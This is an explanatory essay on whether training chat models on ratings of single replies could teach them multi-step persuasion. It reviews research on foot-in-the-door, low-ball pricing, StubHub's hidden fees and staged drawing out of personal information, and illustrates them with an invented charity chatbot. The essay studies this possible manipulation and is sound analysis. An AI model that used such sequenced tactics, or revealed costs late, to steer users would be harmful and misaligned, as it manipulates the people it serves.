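# Can rating chatbot replies one at a time teach models multi-step persuasion tactics?

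## How chat models are trained on ratings of single replies

A chat model is a language model that a company has adapted for conversation, usually in part by training it on people's ratings of single replies. A person reads the conversation so far, then either marks which of two candidate replies is better or judges whether a single reply is good. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that people rated highly. Social psychologists have long studied persuasion tactics that depend on several messages sent in a particular order. Could ratings of single replies teach a chat model such a sequence, even though nobody rated the sequence itself?

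In an invented exchange, a person tells a charity's chatbot, "I'd like to help stray dogs, but money is tight." The chatbot answers, "Would you sign our petition? It's free and takes ten seconds." The person writes, "Sure, done." The chatbot replies, "Thank you! Since you clearly care about these dogs, could you give $20 a month?"

On its own, the petition reply looks considerate because it takes the lack of money seriously. The last reply is a little pushy, but charities do ask for donations. If signing made the person more likely to agree to the $20 request, the exchange used what psychologists call foot-in-the-door, a small request that prepares the way for a larger one. Whether training could produce this tactic depends on some details that are easy to confuse.

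### What a rater sees

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the fuller public accounts of the rater's job. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task or topic they liked. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

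A worker in this position has seen the whole conversation so far but not what comes next. In the charity exchange, the worker would first choose between the petition reply and, say, an immediate request for $20, and then type "Sure, done". When the $20 request appears later, the worker judges it as someone who has already signed the petition.

Other formats show raters a different number of replies. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs per prompt. Consumer products often show a single reply with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. All of these formats produce per-turn ratings, which are human judgments of one reply made with the conversation so far in view.

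Even datasets of long conversations often record preferences between single replies. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people normally give a preference only on the last reply of a conversation, though some projects collect one at every turn. Trainers can then split a long conversation into many separate training prompts. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on scoring longer conversations, notes that the pairs in existing multi-turn datasets often differ only in the final turn. Such a pair can show which last reply people preferred, but not which way of conducting the whole conversation they would have preferred.

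### From comparisons to a score

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers commonly train a second model to predict them. This reward model takes in a history and a candidate reply and returns one number, the reward. The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a history *h* and two replies *A* and *B* with rewards *r*, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

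$$P(A \succ B \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(h,A) - r(h,B))}}$$

If the petition reply gets a reward of 1.2 and the immediate $20 request gets 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the petition. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal rewards would give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked the petition and 1.31 if the rater picked the $20 request.

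The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general version in *Direct Preference Optimization*: two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the history. Since both replies in a comparison follow the same history, the comparisons give no direct information about which history is better. For example, comparing two replies to someone who has just signed a petition can show which reply is better, but not whether it is good that the person signed. A trained reward model will still give a reward whether or not the person signed, but the difference between those rewards comes from how the network happens to generalize.

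In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated. When they gave a reply a 73% chance of being preferred, raters preferred it about 73% of the time. Their accuracy was slightly higher on the first exchange of a conversation and nearly constant after that. The human labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

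### From a score to a changed model

The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. In reinforcement learning, the trainers take a conversation history from a dataset, have the policy generate a reply, score the reply with the reward model, and adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a common recent variant. The policy wrote 16 replies to each history, and the update credited each reply with its reward minus the average of the 16. If the petition reply scores 1.2 and the average is 0.7, it gets +0.5 and becomes more likely. Any part of the reward that depends only on the history cancels in the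 subtraction, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In place of a separately learned reward, the method uses how much more likely a reply has become than it was under the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage (on a logarithmic scale, times a constant). Lambert observes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected reply's falling further. Preference optimization is the general name for training that makes the replies people prefer more likely, whether through a reward model or directly from comparisons.

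Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need slightly different handling because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, they come without a second reply for comparison. *KTO* (2024) describes a method for training on such ratings. It makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, each measured against a baseline, and trainers can give the bad ratings more weight than the good ones. A company can also use the ratings in reinforcement learning as one reward among several. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

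In their standard form, all of these methods train the model only on the reply that the person or the reward model judged. The earlier turns are only input, and Lambert notes that trainers mask them from the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. So when a rater approves of the $20 request, that example makes the model more likely to ask for $20 after a signature, but it doesn't directly make the petition reply more or less likely.

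### What people rate, what they see, and how far credit travels

Per-turn rating may be able to teach more than single moves, because it involves three design choices that a developer can set separately.

Raters can judge a single reply or a whole conversation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue for comparing whole conversations, and train on such comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. It can answer anyway or ask the user for details, and a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. A rater would have the same problem with the petition reply, whose main effect, if it has one, comes two messages later.

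A per-turn rater also normally sees the history, so an earlier reply can affect how they judge a later one. Someone who has just signed may judge the $20 request more favorably than someone who has not. The rating of the second reply then partly reflects the first, even though the rater meant to judge only the second.

Whether this ever reaches the first reply depends on how the training assigns credit. Write *r*ₜ for the reward of the chatbot's reply at turn *t*. The return from that turn is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the conversation, with later ones possibly counting for less:

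$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts for an earlier reply. At 0, each reply gets credit only for its own reward, which makes the training short-sighted, or myopic. At 1, each reply also gets full credit for every later reward.

In the charity example, again with invented numbers, the petition reply scores 1.2 and the $20 request after it scores 0.9. The chatbot could instead open with a list of free ways to help, which scores 1.5, and then say a friendly goodbye, which scores 0.2. With γ at 0, the list scores higher than the petition, 1.5 to 1.2. With γ at 1, the petition path scores higher, 2.1 to 1.7. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.43. The ratings are the same in both cases, and each is still a rating of a single reply. The result also depends on comparing the 0.9 with the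 0.2, which pairwise judgments don't determine because the two replies follow different histories. Thumbs ratings could in principle do this better, because a thumbs-up rate can be interpreted without comparing the reply to another one.

Lambert reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses a discount factor of 1, which means later rewards count as much as immediate ones. But the steps here are the tokens, or word pieces, within one reply, and the episode ends when the reply does. The next prompt comes from the dataset, regardless of what the model wrote. If the steps are counted as conversational turns, which is what matters for multi-step persuasion, this standard setup has a discount factor of 0.

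*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, makes a related distinction between static settings, where the transcript is fixed in advance, and interactive ones, where the model's reply changes what the user writes next. Training can credit the earlier petition for the outcome of the $20 request only if it includes interactive settings or at least keeps whole conversations together.

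Some training credits a reply for what happens later in the conversation. Besides their single-reply runs, Baldo and colleagues trained a counseling model in conversations with a simulated patient, with up to four model replies in each. The reward model still scored each reply separately, given the conversation up to that point, but the training then averaged the scores and gave every reply the same credit. A first reply can therefore gain from a high score on the fourth. The fourth can also gain from the first, which would not happen if each reply were credited with a return, because a return counts only rewards from that reply onward. *EIBench* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, describes the same even spread as standard for this family of methods when the only reward is for the final outcome, and adds a separate reward for each turn to distinguish helpful turns from harmful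 ones.

Baldo and colleagues write that developers typically train policies on one user-facing reply at a time. That is probably the best default assumption for the big commercial models, but Lambert points out that the makers of leading models have not published their full training processes, so the discount factor across turns is generally unknown for any particular product.

### Three ways to select for a behavior

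People often say that ratings "select for" some behavior, and the phrase covers three processes. The weight updates described above are one of them.

Ratings can also decide which examples go into the training data. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, keep the ones that the reward model scores highest, and train the model to imitate those. Workers' choices in Anthropic's interface also affected the data, though less directly, because the reply that a worker picked became part of the history for the rest of the conversation. If workers tend to pick the petition reply, the dataset will contain many histories in which somebody has just signed a petition.

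The third process is the choice between finished or half-finished versions of a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports choosing the initial fine-tuned model partly by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. OpenAI tests a candidate update on a small share of ChatGPT users before launch and looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Usage can't be traced to any single reply. If one version keeps people coming back because of how its replies work in sequence, that counts in the version's favor, even if each weight update during training considered only the immediate reply.

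This last kind of selection is weak. A choice among eight candidate versions provides at most three bits of information, whereas the single-reply runs by Baldo and colleagues scored 512 replies at each of 200 training steps. Choosing between versions is therefore unlikely to create an elaborate tactic, but it could well preserve one that had already appeared for another reason.

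## Foot-in-the-door and the psychology of commitment

If signing a petition didn't change how people respond to a later request for $20, there would be no sequence for a model to learn from ratings. So it matters whether foot-in-the-door works on people, how well, and under what conditions. The larger, later request is called the target request, and researchers usually measure success by compliance, the share of people who agree to it.

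### The 1966 experiments

In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported two experiments in Palo Alto, California. For the first, they chose 156 women from the telephone directory and randomly divided them into four groups. A man who said he was from the "California Consumers' Group" phoned three of the groups. He asked one group to answer questions about their household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. He asked the second group the same favor, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents for now. He told the third group about the organization and its survey but made no request. The fourth group got no call.

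Three days later, a caller asked the women in all four groups to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products. In the first group, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of the women who had received no earlier call. The rate was 33.3% among women who had only agreed to the survey in the first call, and 27.8% among those who had only heard it described.

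With about 40 women in each group, the true gap between the 52.8% and the 22.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 percentage points. The two middle figures are too close to 22.2% to show an effect. The experiment is decent evidence that doing a small favor makes people more likely to do a large one, but weak evidence about whether merely promising to do the small favor has that effect.

The second, more famous experiment tested how similar the two requests have to be. Residents received one of four small requests or none, depending on their block. The small requests were to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition to California's senators, either about safe driving or about keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which households had received which request, asked residents to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their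 front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would have hidden most of the house. Agreement was 76% among people who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, about 47% across the other three small requests, and under 20% among people with no earlier request. Even a petition about keeping California beautiful seems to have made people more willing to display an ugly sign about driving when a stranger asked.

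Textbooks usually explain these results by claiming that agreeing to the first request changes the person who agrees. The second experiment doesn't test that. *The safe-driving sign study*, Macmillan Learning's commentary on the original paper, points out that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had first approached, whether or not the person had agreed to the small request. They didn't report how many had. In the first experiment, about two thirds agreed to the soap questions, and none of the women who refused them later agreed to the home visit. That could be because agreeing to the first request made women more likely to agree to the second, or because some people would refuse any request.

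Counting everyone keeps the comparison fair. If two thirds of the first group agreed to the soap questions, and only they agreed to the visit, then compliance among them was about 79%. Comparing that with 22.2% would exaggerate the effect, because the group with no earlier call also contained women who would have refused the soap questions. If those women would have refused the visit as well, the right comparison is between 79% and about 33%. Training on the results of whole conversations would face the same issue, since a chatbot has to make its small request before it is clear who will agree, and anyone put off by the request counts against it.

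### Why a small favor might lead to a larger one

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews the experiments and identifies six psychological processes that a small first request can set off. Some make people more likely to agree to the larger request that follows, and others make them less likely. Burger argues that this explains why the tactic works in some studies and backfires in others. Four of the six processes matter most in a conversation.

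Freedman and Fraser suspected something close to what psychologists now call self-perception, the theory that people often have only weak attitudes and work out what they think by observing what they do. Someone who has just signed a petition for stray dogs concludes that they are the kind of person who helps stray dogs, so they see themselves slightly differently when the next request comes.

People are also motivated to act consistently, partly because they value consistency itself and partly because others think better of them for it. Commitment is the narrower feeling of being bound to continue something one has started or agreed to. It is also a common explanation for the low-ball, in which someone gets an agreement on good terms and then makes them worse.

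Reactance, the resistance people feel when somebody seems to be pushing them, works against the tactic. A second request right after the first can easily feel like a push.

These accounts make partly different predictions about what should happen if researchers pay people for the first favor, wait before the second request, or have someone else make it:

| Process | Payment for the first favor | A delay before the second request | A different person asks |
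|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Weakens the tactic, because the money explains the favor | Makes little difference while the new self-view lasts | Makes little difference |
| Consistency | Weakens it, if people no longer see the favor as their own choice | Weakens it as the first favor slips from memory | Weakens it only so far as people want to look consistent to the first requester |
| Commitment | Weakens it, if people feel less responsible for having agreed | Weakens it, because the second request looks like a separate matter | Weakens it, because the agreement was with somebody else |
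| Reactance | No clear prediction | Helps the tactic, because the pressure eases | Helps the tactic, because nobody has asked twice |

The prediction about payment has held up. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) gave some people $1 for signing a petition about homelessness. These people were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they agreed less often to work on a canned food drive. People told they were helpful showed the opposite pattern. The chatbot in the charity exchange uses a similar label when it says, "Since you clearly care about these dogs". Three of the four accounts in the table can explain why payment reduces later agreement, so the payment result alone isn't enough to choose among those three.

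The delay between requests and the identity of the requester are more informative. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied both in *When Manipulation Backfires*. After people had agreed to a small request, they got a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. They agreed more often than people who heard only the large request, except when the same person asked again immediately, where the tactic backfired. This fits reactance, but it is hard to explain if commitment to the first requester is the main process. In their review *Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) suggest another reason, that someone who has just done a favor feels it is the other side's turn.

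A chatbot that asks for a signature and then immediately for $20 in the same conversation is the same requester with no delay, which is the one situation where Chartrand and colleagues found that foot-in-the-door failed. A chatbot that remembers people between sessions could instead wait two days before making the second request.

Long delays also cause a problem for the self-perception account. Dolinski (2009) points out that the theory rests on an unstated assumption that nothing relevant happens between the two requests. In two studies, he found that people normally receive several requests a day, granting some and refusing others. A self-view formed by putting a small sign in a window would have to last through two weeks of granting and refusing other requests. This objection mostly doesn't apply within a single chat.

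Direct measurements of how people see themselves have given mixed results. Cialdini and Goldstein describe an experiment by Gorassini and Olson in which a small favor made people rate themselves as more helpful but no more likely to agree to the next request. Burger and Caldwell did find a link between self-ratings and later agreement, but only for the part of a helpfulness scale about providing support to others. In an experiment by Dolinski, people who tried to do the first favor and failed were still more likely to agree to the second request. Afterwards, they rated themselves as more submissive but not more altruistic.

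The results may be mixed partly because people differ in how much they care about consistency. Cialdini and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this, and found that only high scorers showed the foot-in-the-door effect. In a later experiment, which Cialdini and Goldstein also describe, reminding low scorers of how helpful they had been before made them less likely to agree to the next request. A reply such as "Since you clearly care about these dogs" might therefore persuade some people and put off others. A chatbot that could tell them apart would persuade more people than one that used the tactic on everybody.

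### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have generally found that foot-in-the-door has a small effect. The correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one is about .09 to .17. If 40% of people would agree to the large request on its own, a correlation of .09 means that about 49% would agree after a small first request, and .17 means about 57%. In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, the correlation was about .32. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports that nobody has since found an effect as large as the original.

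Effects this small are easy to miss. With 40 people per group, an experiment would find a statistically significant result for a true change from 40% to 49% only about one time in eight, and even for a change to 57% only about one time in three. Detecting the smaller change reliably would take close to 500 people per group. A popular chatbot has that many conversations very quickly, so a tactic too weak to show up reliably in a psychology laboratory could still have a measurable effect in a company's data.

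More recently, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 effect sizes from studies in which people first did, remembered or imagined something good. The studies covered 31,242 people. They included foot-in-the-door experiments only if both requests were prosocial, such as volunteering or giving to charity. For these experiments, the average effect was a Hedges' *g* of −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.29), where *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. In their coding, negative values mean that one good deed led to another. In the example above, an effect of this size would raise compliance from 40% to roughly 60%.

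That effect is a little larger than in the older meta-analyses, and it applies to requests like those in the charity exchange. It may not apply to a chatbot that sells subscriptions, because Ferguson and colleagues left out experiments with morally neutral requests, such as invitations to take part in market research.

Ferguson and colleagues mainly studied whether doing one good deed makes people less willing to do another. Someone who has just signed the petition, for example, might feel that they have done their part and can refuse the $20 with a clear conscience. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and individual studies have found evidence both for and against it. In three of the studies that Ferguson and colleagues discuss, people wrote about their own good qualities. Those in the first study then gave less to charity, those in the second behaved more generously, and the third,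 a replication of the first, found no difference. Across all the studies, licensing was reliable only when researchers measured bad behavior, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25). One good deed reliably led to another only in the foot-in-the-door experiments. Ferguson and colleagues write that current theories can't readily explain this pattern.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski directly replicated Freedman and Fraser's household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003, making a small request first raised compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, the effect was not significant in either country, and people were less willing to agree overall than they had been in 2003.

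A direct replication is limited here because people no longer take the same phone request the same way. Few people today would let five or six strange men go through their cupboards because of a phone call, and if hardly anyone agrees under any condition, a small first request can make little difference. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute the results to how closely the procedure resembles real life, which would make them sensitive to changes in how people treat such calls. The replication is good evidence against expecting 52.8% compliance from this script in other times and places, but much weaker evidence that foot-in-the-door has stopped working in general, since the meta-analyses cover many other kinds of request.

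### Door-in-the-face

A related tactic, which psychologists call door-in-the-face, starts with a large request and follows it with a smaller one. The chatbot could ask for $200 a month, hear "No way", and then say, "I understand. Would $20 be possible?" Cialdini and colleagues introduced the tactic in 1975 and explained it by reciprocal concessions. The requester has come down from $200, so the other person feels some obligation to give way too.

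According to Cialdini and Goldstein, door-in-the-face stops working if a different person makes the second request, and it works less well after a delay. This pattern is almost the reverse of what Chartrand and colleagues found for foot-in-the-door, and it suits a chatbot well. The tactic also fails if the second request is as large as the first, so keeping someone talking isn't enough to explain it. Guilt about the first refusal may play some part, but guilt should work just as well when a different person makes the second request. People are less likely to agree if they suspect a sales trick, which may be why the tactic works better for good causes.

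Door-in-the-face has also held up in a direct replication. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) found compliance rates similar to those in the original 1975 study. They asked 410 people on the University of Cologne campus the same questions as in that study, as they report in *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

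Rating single replies would probably discourage this tactic more than it would discourage foot-in-the-door. Asking someone for $200 a month just after they have said that money is tight immediately looks bad to a rater, whereas asking them to sign a free petition looks kind.

### A chatbot that asks for a small favor first

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people making requests of other people. But *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020) tested foot-in-the-door with a chatbot in a randomized online experiment. The researchers built a customer-service chatbot for a bank using IBM's Watson Assistant, a commercial system that predates the current generation of chat models. They recruited German participants through Facebook groups and had them ask the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States.

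At the end of the conversation, the chatbot asked every participant to fill out a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. It first asked some participants to rate the conversation from one to five stars, and made the larger request as soon as they had done so. The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. In the more human version it called itself Alex, said "I", asked how people were and responded to their answers.

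Among the 153 people in the analysis, 63% agreed to the questionnaire with neither the star rating nor the human touches, 77% with the star rating alone, 84% with the human touches alone, and 95% with both. After adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics, the odds of agreeing were 2.5 times as high with the star rating as without it. This effect was only just statistically significant, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 6.2. The human touches had a larger estimated effect, with an odds ratio of about 4.

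Here the same requester asked twice with no delay, the combination that backfired in Chartrand and colleagues' study. The tactic may have worked this time because a longer questionnaire about the chatbot continues what the star rating began, so it may feel less like a second favor. Adam and colleagues chose this format because it had worked well in earlier research. A monthly donation after a petition is a bigger jump, even for the same cause. Adam and colleagues also expected the tactic to work better when people felt more of a human presence in the chat, but they found no significant effect. If foot-in-the-door works mainly because people want to see themselves as consistent, a chatbot may not need to seem human to use it.

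The study measured whether people clicked "Yes", and the conversation ended there whatever they chose. The exclusions are a more serious problem. The researchers removed 97 people who failed a check on whether they had noticed the chatbot's behavior, then another 22 who had refused the small request, which was to give a star rating. Freedman and Fraser kept people who refused the small request in their analysis. Only participants who received the small request could refuse it, so dropping the refusers removed uncooperative people from that group but not from the group it was compared with.

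As a rough estimate, suppose that about equal numbers of people received each version before the 22 were dropped, and that all 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, as every such refuser did in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment. Agreement would then have been about 65% with the star rating and 74% without it. The two rates would have been equal if about eight of the 22 had agreed.

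## Staged disclosure of costs and of personal information

Foot-in-the-door needs two separate requests. In staged disclosure of costs, a seller or a chatbot makes a single request and gets the person to agree before revealing the full cost. In staged disclosure of personal information, a chatbot draws out details a little at a time, often while offering apparent confidences of its own. In both cases, people commit themselves before they know everything that will be asked of them. A buyer doesn't yet know the final price, and someone who mentions sleeping badly doesn't know that they will be discussing their salary ten minutes later.

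### Raising the price after someone has agreed

In a typical low-ball, a car salesperson agrees on a price with a customer, then pretends to discover that the dealership would lose money on the deal and asks for another $500. Cialdini, Cacioppo, Bassett and Miller tested the tactic in three experiments in 1978. In the first, they asked psychology students to take part in a study. Some students heard at the outset that it would start at 7 a.m., and others heard this only after they had agreed. About 24% of the first group turned up, compared with 53% of the second. Both groups knew the same things about the study by the time they made their final decision, but had learned them in a different order.

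Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 such studies from English-language journals. In the low-ball groups, 53.7% of people agreed to the more demanding request, compared with 32.6% of those who heard only that request. The odds of agreeing (the number of people who agree for each one who refuses) rose from about 0.48 to about 1.16, an odds ratio of 2.41. As a correlation, the effect is .21, a little larger than for foot-in-the-door.

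Burger and Caputo added up the participants from all the studies, which can mislead when studies differ in size and in how appealing the request is. Here it barely changes the result, since the average difference within the 19 studies is about 22 percentage points and the difference in the combined totals is 21. Unpublished failures are a bigger concern, because the search covered only journal articles. Still, 15 of the 19 studies found more agreement in the low-ball group, and most of them took place in the field, with people who didn't know they were in a study.

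### How far the price can rise

The tactic seems to work best when the increase is small. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked one group of people to donate $2 to the American Cancer Society straight away. They asked three other groups for a smaller amount, then asked those who agreed to bring their total to $2 by giving an additional sum for a special cancer program.

| First request | Added after agreement | Gave the full $2 |
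|---|---|---|
| $2 | Nothing | 26.3% (10 of 38) |
| $1.50 | 50 cents | 40.5% (15 of 37) |
| $1 | $1 | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 50 cents | $1.50 | 10.8% (4 of 37) |

The gap between 40.5% and 10.8% is too large to plausibly be chance. But the groups were small, and neither figure differs reliably from the 26.3% who gave when asked for $2 straight away. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small increases work better than large ones, but weaker evidence that a large increase works worse than asking for the full amount at the start.

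Burger and Caputo looked for the same pattern in the few other studies whose costs they could express as numbers, such as dollars or math questions. When the cost rose by at least half, 27.6% of people agreed after a low-ball and 35.5% agreed without one. When it rose by less than half, the figures were 60.3% and 47.6%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Burger and Caputo also used the donation experiment as a guide for choosing the 50% dividing line, then included that experiment in both totals. Without it, the figures for large increases are 37% and 39%, with 100 people in each group. A large increase probably removes the tactic's benefit, but most of the evidence that it makes the tactic backfire comes from one experiment.

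Large increases may fail for two reasons. One is reactance, the resistance to pressure that can also spoil foot-in-the-door. If a raffle ticket suddenly goes from $5 to $15, people may suspect a trick. The other is anchoring, where people judge a price by how far it is from the first one they heard. A ticket at $5.50 seems close enough to $5, while $15 seems expensive even to someone who might have paid it without hearing the lower price. According to Burger and Caputo, nobody had directly tested either explanation. The basic procedure raises the price only once, so these results don't show what would happen if a chatbot split a large increase into several small ones.

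### Why people stick to an agreement that has become worse

Cialdini and colleagues thought that once people decide to take part in a study or buy a car, they become committed to the action and resist changing their minds, even when the terms change. In the 1978 experiments, the tactic worked only if people had freely chosen to agree, which fits this explanation.

Burger and Petty proposed in 1981 that people feel obligated to the person who asked. They found that the effect shrank or disappeared when someone else made the more demanding request. Commitment to the action alone would not explain this, since the action was the same whoever asked.

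People may also worry that backing out will make them seem insincere or cheap. Burger and Cornelius tested this in 2003 by having requesters interrupt people before they could answer the first request. People who never got to say "yes" aloud agreed to the higher price less often than those who did. However, Burger and Caputo point out that this result fits all three explanations, because stating a commitment publicly also strengthens it. They think all three processes probably contribute.

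The differences between these explanations matter more with a chatbot than with a salesperson. If the low-ball works because people commit to the action, a payment page could raise the price as well as the chatbot could. If it works because they feel obliged to the requester, they would have to feel that they owe something to a piece of software, and handing them over to a payment page should weaken the tactic. If it works through self-presentation, they would have to care how they appear to the software. The 19 studies date from 1978 to 2014, so none tested a modern chat model, and the low-ball might work less well in a chat than between people.

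In the charity exchange, suppose the person agrees to give $20 a month. The chatbot replies, "Wonderful! With the processing fee, that comes to $22." This 10% increase is well within the range where the low-ball seems to work. The reply is accurate, and it helps the person by giving the real price before they pay. The problem is that the chatbot could have mentioned the fee when it first asked for the money.

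### What happened when StubHub hid its fees until checkout

A company can also discover that late disclosure is profitable without knowing any of this psychology, by testing two versions of a product. StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, ran such a test in August 2015. It had been showing prices with all fees included. It randomly assigned half of its US visitors to a version that showed only the sellers' prices at first and added the fees, about 15% of the price, at checkout. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analyzed the results, which covered several million users over about ten days.

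Visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more on average. They were 14.1% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent about 5% more and tended to choose seats closer to the stage. These are relative differences, so about 114 people bought for every 100 who would have bought with the fees shown upfront.

Many people did react badly to the fee. Of those who reached the final page, 18.5% bought tickets when the fee was shown late, compared with 33.4% when it was shown upfront. But the lower initial prices brought roughly twice as many visits to that page, which more than made up for the lower purchase rate. People shown the fee late also went back to look at other tickets more often, which suggests that the late fee had made prices harder to compare.

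Hiding the fees clearly still worked on frequent visitors, who might be expected to have learned about them. The effect on revenue was about 15% for people with at least ten recent visits, compared with about 22% for new visitors. The first figure is imprecise, so the true gap could be much wider or close to zero. Among people who bought something during the experiment, those who had seen the fees late were about 3% less likely to abandon the site over the following year. Blake and colleagues caution against reading much into this, since a purchase also teaches people that the site is reliable. Still, a company tracking customer retention would have found no reason in those figures to stop hiding the fees.

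After the experiment, StubHub switched its whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. In August 2024, the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued the company, accusing it of misleading consumers with hidden fees and manipulative design, according to Deceptive Design, a website about such practices.

The StubHub result resembles the low-ball, but it isn't good evidence for the psychology of commitment, because nobody had asked the shoppers for anything or heard them agree. Blake and colleagues suggest that some people bought because they already thought of the ticket as theirs and didn't want to lose it, or because searching again was too much trouble. Either explanation would also apply to a chat in which someone spends ten minutes choosing a flight with an assistant and then learns about the baggage fee.

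Revealing fees late doesn't always increase sales, either. Blake and colleagues discuss a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues of over 34,000 customers of a large German cinema, which hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started to buy a ticket, but more of them gave up when they saw the full price, and the two effects canceled out. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues argue that such tactics do little when customers can leave by just clicking the back button. But leaving was just as easy on StubHub, so this can't be the whole explanation. Cinema customers usually have one film in mind, while StubHub's users had to compare many tickets at different prices, which is harder when the fees are hidden.

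A company that chose between versions of a sales chatbot based on revenue could likewise end up with one that mentions fees late, even if nobody had checked when the fees came up. The cinema study is a reason to expect this for some products but not others.

### Drawing out personal information

People who are getting to know each other usually take turns disclosing personal information. One complains about a job, the other admits to having once lost one, and eventually they share things they would not have told a stranger. Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory (1973) holds that relationships deepen as people disclose more. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalized language models, summarizes this disclosure as growing in breadth (the range of topics and the time and detail spent on each) and depth (how intimate the information is). The process is usually compared to an onion,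 with ordinary facts about a person in the outer layers and their deepest emotions, especially painful ones, at the center.

The theory combines escalation, which means asking for mild information before more intimate information, with reciprocity, which means giving some information in exchange. A chatbot could use either one without the other. Both appear in the "fast friends" experiments by Aron and colleagues, in which people exchanged increasingly personal disclosures. *MATE* (2025), a paper on empathy in language models, adds that the result depends on whether each response suits the depth of what the other person has just revealed.

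A computer can play one side of this exchange. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that both reciprocity and the order of the questions affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer. The computer's own disclosures were not very intimate. For example, it said that it could run at up to 266 MHz but was rarely used to its full potential because most users didn't need such speeds. It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People disclosed more after statements like this than when the computer only asked the questions. In a second experiment, Moon found evidence that intimate exchanges can also affect how people behave in later interactions. Personal information may therefore be a step towards a sale as well as valuable in itself.

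### Which part of the exchange does the work

More recent evidence supports the effect of order but suggests it is small. Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure decisions*, gave 1,276 people in the UK an online questionnaire with 18 personal questions, on topics from shopping to drug use and sexual preferences. People could decline to answer any of them. Those who got the mildest questions first answered 93.9% of the questionnaire, compared with 89.8% for those who got the most invasive questions first and 91.4% for those who got a random order. The first two groups differed by about three quarters of a question per person. Almost everyone answered nearly all the questions, which left little room for a larger effect.

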